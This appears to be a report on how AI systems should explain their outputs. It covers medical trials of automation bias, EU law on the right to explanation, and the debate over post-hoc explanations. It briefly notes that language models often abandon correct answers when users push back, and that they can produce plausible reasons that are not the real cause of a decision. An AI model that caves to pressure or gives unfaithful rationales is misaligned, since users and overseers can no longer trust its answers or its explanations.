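Outside experiments, users don't have to check an AI's answers, and most don't visibly do so. In the chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 that Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned only 28.7% of the checkable answers they replied to. Many of these conversations come from people who chose to share them publicly and who may not be typical users.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five replies to checkable answers, users questioned the answers in about 71% or more of those replies. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were more likely to be in this group than those that began with a writing task (14.0% compared with 5.2%). This may be partly because users can often see whether a technical fix has worked, but the study did not test that explanation.

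Users were only slightly more likely to ask for support or dispute an answer when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. The link was a little stronger for asking for support, particularly in technical conversations. These are correlations, and chatbots may express more uncertainty in answers that users would have questioned anyway.

The 28.7% rate measures how often users question answers, not how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, because the records don't include whether each answer was correct. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and users question 29, they might question all ten wrong answers, or only about three if they choose at random.

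Users who questioned an answer in the conversation were asking the system that had given it. As Kim and colleagues note, language models often change their answers when users challenge them, so a retraction is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong.

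## What professionals, affected people and regulators need from a rationale

When a hospital program advises sending a patient home, a doctor has to accept or reject the advice within minutes. The patient may later want to challenge the decision, and a certifier may have to judge whether other hospitals should use the program. A rationale that suits one of them may be of little use to the others.

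The engineering association IEEE's standard 7001-2021 (P7001 in draft) sets levels of transparency for five groups. The needs in the table come from IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* and from Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez's *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025). The last column is an interpretation in terms of the three goals.

| Group | What the group needs | What matters most in a rationale |
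|---|---|---|
| Users | A simple way to understand what the system is doing and why | Explainability, and verifiability when they must act on one answer |
| The wider public and bystanders | General information about the system and how it works | Explainability |
| Safety certifiers | Access to the system's processes, and a record of how its makers tested it | Credibility, over many cases |
| Accident investigators | A trace of the internal steps that may have caused a failure | Faithfulness |
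| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Enough transparency to give sound advice in a dispute | Faithfulness, and verifiability |

The draft standard's scale for users runs from 0 to 5. A system reaches level 1 with general documentation, level 3 by answering "why?" about particular cases and level 4 by answering "what if?". A chatbot could fit that description of level 4 even if it invented its answers to both kinds of question. Winikoff and colleagues therefore propose a scoresheet that also covers how reliable a system's explanations are and what its makers did to make them reliable.

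An applicant rejected by a bank doesn't fit neatly into any of the five groups, because the bank is the user of the credit program and the applicant has more at stake than a bystander. The applicant may depend on what a lawyer or a court can find out.

### Doctors and a biased program

American regulators had recommended explanations as a way for clinicians to catch a program's mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a 2023 *JAMA* study, described in Medical Xpress' *Study finds clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023). In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, saw their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

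The clinicians assessed two cases without AI advice, to measure their own accuracy. Six came with a program's estimates, and in three the researchers had deliberately biased the program. One biased version rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the program had relied on. For the biased versions, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in the oldest patients.

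| Advice | Change from the clinicians' own accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary program | +2.9 |
| Ordinary program with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased program | −11.3 |
| Biased program with heatmap | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased program, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit. According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions patients did not have.

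Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such obvious signs of a faulty program. The heatmaps contained the evidence needed to reject the advice, but to use it, a clinician had to know what a heatmap means and recognize that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia. The participants were not radiologists, who might have read the heatmaps better.

Radiologists can be misled too, especially by a program they have come to trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Ten correct suggestions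 are weak evidence about an adviser that may be wrong 30% of the time, since it would get ten in a row right about once in 35 attempts.

### Doctors and language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Later trials have mostly found larger benefits, but they also show the effects of wrong advice.

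*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial with planted errors, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

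Doctors who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose recommendations were flawed in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. If the scores cover all six cases and the whole loss came from the flawed ones, the loss was about 28 points per flawed case. Every participant had taken a 20-hour training course and had access to the AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the course helped or how the doctors would have done without the AI. It does show that flawed recommendations still lowered scores substantially after the training.

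A warning about the particular case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with training in AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this group was also shown an accuracy rating and a traffic light that averaged the verdicts of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Other models may also spot planted errors more easily than natural ones, because models tend to make the same natural mistakes.

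In trials without planted errors, doctors often fail to use correct advice. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, difficult cases to diagnose. Participants who saw GPT-5's suggestions listed the correct diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases, against 37.2% for those who didn't. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. When participants were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, they corrected themselves in only 85 of 178 cases.

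Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only 1 of 69 initially right answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The 69 are probably all the answers that started out right, whether or not GPT-5 was wrong, so this figure probably understates how often bad advice changed a right answer. The AI group made about half of the trial's 556 evaluations, and about a quarter of its initial answers were right, which gives about 70. If GPT-5 was wrong on 23% of these cases, as it was overall, only about 16 of the 69 answers were followed by an incorrect suggestion.

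Some agreement with wrong advice is coincidence, because doctors and AI systems can make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this coincidental agreement by also generating suggestions that doctors never saw. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if it was hidden. The best estimate of overreliance is therefore the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant. Visible suggestions raised overall accuracy by 12.3 points. One of the researchers is affiliated with the tool's maker.

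### Step-by-step reasons and citations

These trials tested AI advice as a whole, whereas *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared different forms of it. The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

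| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI, in points | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| A ranked list of five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

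Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons followed the model's wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw lists of diagnoses, but about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasons help doctors catch the model's errors therefore holds only in comparison with the lists, which may have discouraged radiologists from considering other diagnoses. Radiologists with step-by-step reasons did better partly because they accepted more correct advice and partly because the advice they saw had one more correct diagnosis in 20.

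Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for the accuracy of the advice. But the reasons had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased answers greatly reduced the benefit doctors got from AI advice, and adding the model's reasoning did not restore it.

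*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of citations in which 46 doctors working in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. The doctors judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers cases where either the doctor's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both.

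| The doctor's view of the sources | Switched when the AI was right | Kept their answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Switching to the AI's answer was a good policy in the top row of the table, where the AI was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%), although doctors gave up 15 right answers there, which Chanda and colleagues call a safety risk. Even when no source seemed to support the AI's advice, it was right in 50 of 75 cases. Across the table, doctors followed wrong advice 17 times and failed to follow right advice 61 times. The published counts imply that always copying the AI would have been about 87.5% accurate.

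The 17 mistakes could still do harm, and how much depends on the disease. The researchers also did not assign the sources at random, so a doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it.

### A refused phone contract

A doctor can order another test, but someone refused by an automated system often has only the explanation to work with. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer, whom the courts call CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency said it had given certain data about her equal weight, and gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which did not match the refusal.

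Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. Article 15 entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

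The Court ruled that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

- The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of their data the system used.
- A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.
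- A national court may accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

According to the Court, the right is meant to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. Requiring the information to be intelligible serves explainability. The words "actually applied" also require faithfulness, so a convincing reason that played no part in the refusal would not be enough.

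The ruling does less for verifiability. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to each of her details and a list of scores from the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's proposal. Another part of Article 15 lets CK check that her personal data are correct. If the agency says that a fuller explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a court or data protection authority, which can examine it all and decides how much she may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

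Credibility rightly plays little part here. Showing that the agency's scores are right for 95% of applicants doesn't answer an applicant who says hers is wrong.

An explanation of how different data would have changed a result can be accurate but selective. Suppose an agency's program gives every applicant 100 points, deducts 30 for an address in an area with many unpaid debts and 20 for being under 25, and refuses anyone with fewer than 60. A young applicant from such an area has 50 points. The agency could truthfully tell her that she would have passed with a different address, or if she were older. The first explanation helps her if the agency has her old address, and the second helps if she wants to complain of age discrimination. A court can confirm either one by running the program again with that detail changed, but someone given only one explanation would not learn the other from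 it.

### Decisions that a person makes with AI

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover a decision in which a human plays a real part. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly fills this gap. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for assessing job applicants or creditworthiness. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

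Article 86 mainly serves explainability. Knowing the system's role helps an applicant decide whether to challenge the program or the person who used it. But the article requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, which is less specific than an account of the procedure applied to the applicant's data. A loan officer who simply followed the program might list sensible reasons of their own, and the applicant would struggle to show that these reasons had not affected the decision.

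### The objection to reasons made afterwards

In their 2023 paper *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, the legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen doubt that explanations of opaque systems can support rights of this kind. Nicholson Price sets out their argument in a 2025 review for Jotwell.

1. Some AI systems are too complex for people to understand.
2. To explain one of their decisions, developers use a second, simpler algorithm that approximates how the system might have reached it.
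3. The simpler algorithm can't fully match the original, because if the original were that simple, nobody would need a separate explanation.
4. The explanation is therefore a plausible reason for the decision, with no guarantee that it is the real one.

Babic and Cohen call such explanations insincere. A prisoner who learns a merely plausible reason for being denied parole doesn't know what to change before the next hearing. People who compare their explanations may find that each describes a different rule, and lose trust in the system. No one can rely on the explanations to find out whether the real rule is racist or sexist. Babic and Cohen prefer models simple enough to understand directly where fair procedure or democratic freedom is at stake. In other areas, including much of medicine, they would accept an opaque system if it performs better.

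Their objection is strong against explanations from a second algorithm, which the Court's words "actually applied" also seem to exclude. It is weaker against the "what if" explanations that the Court suggested. If the agency runs its real program with a different address and the applicant passes, that result is a fact about the program, however complex the program is. The result may not hold for other applicants, but she was asking about her own case.

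One possible reply is that a reason can be useful to an affected person even if it isn't what caused the model's decision, because it gives them something to contest. Suppose a bank says it refused a loan because the applicant missed three payments. If the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, the applicant can prove it, and the bank must either reverse its decision or defend it on other grounds. The applicant can also object if the bank has lent to people who missed five payments. Such comparisons, which Babic and Cohen expect to destroy trust, can therefore help applicants.

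This reply works only if the bank has to keep to the reasons it gives. Otherwise the bank could answer each successful challenge with a new reason and never have to change its decision, and a language model could supply new reasons indefinitely. The reply also offers no protection against a hidden unlawful cause. If the program marks down women and the bank's explanations mention only income, each woman may contest her income figure without learning that she was marked down for being a woman. Someone has to test the program on many applications to find this discrimination.

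### What regulators and overseers can use

Two other articles of the AI Act concern the people who oversee high-risk systems, but neither binds the makers of those systems yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 13 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may be dangerous. Where appropriate, they must also state how well it performs for particular groups of people. Most of this is evidence of credibility. The article also calls for information that helps explain the output, where the system can provide it.

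A case in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) shows why certifiers may need more than performance figures. A model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. The records were accurate, but the patients with asthma had survived because the hospital had sent them to intensive care. A test on similar records would have confirmed the model's predictions, even though using those predictions to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

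An explanation showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have alerted almost any lung doctor. A certifier who consults a lung doctor before approving the model can protect every later patient, and has more time to investigate than a clinician reading a heatmap while a patient waits. The certifier also needs to know whether the system's explanations are faithful, and can test this by changing the factors given in them, as Winikoff and colleagues suggest.

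Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that awareness may not be enough, since doctors who had studied how to evaluate AI output still did much worse when the advice was flawed. A certifier could test oversight directly by planting errors in a system's output and counting how many the overseers catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

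Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching a face on camera to a database. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Requiring verification suits this task because comparing two faces takes far less work than searching a database. Both checkers may still make the same mistake, because a search of a large database tends to find people who look alike.
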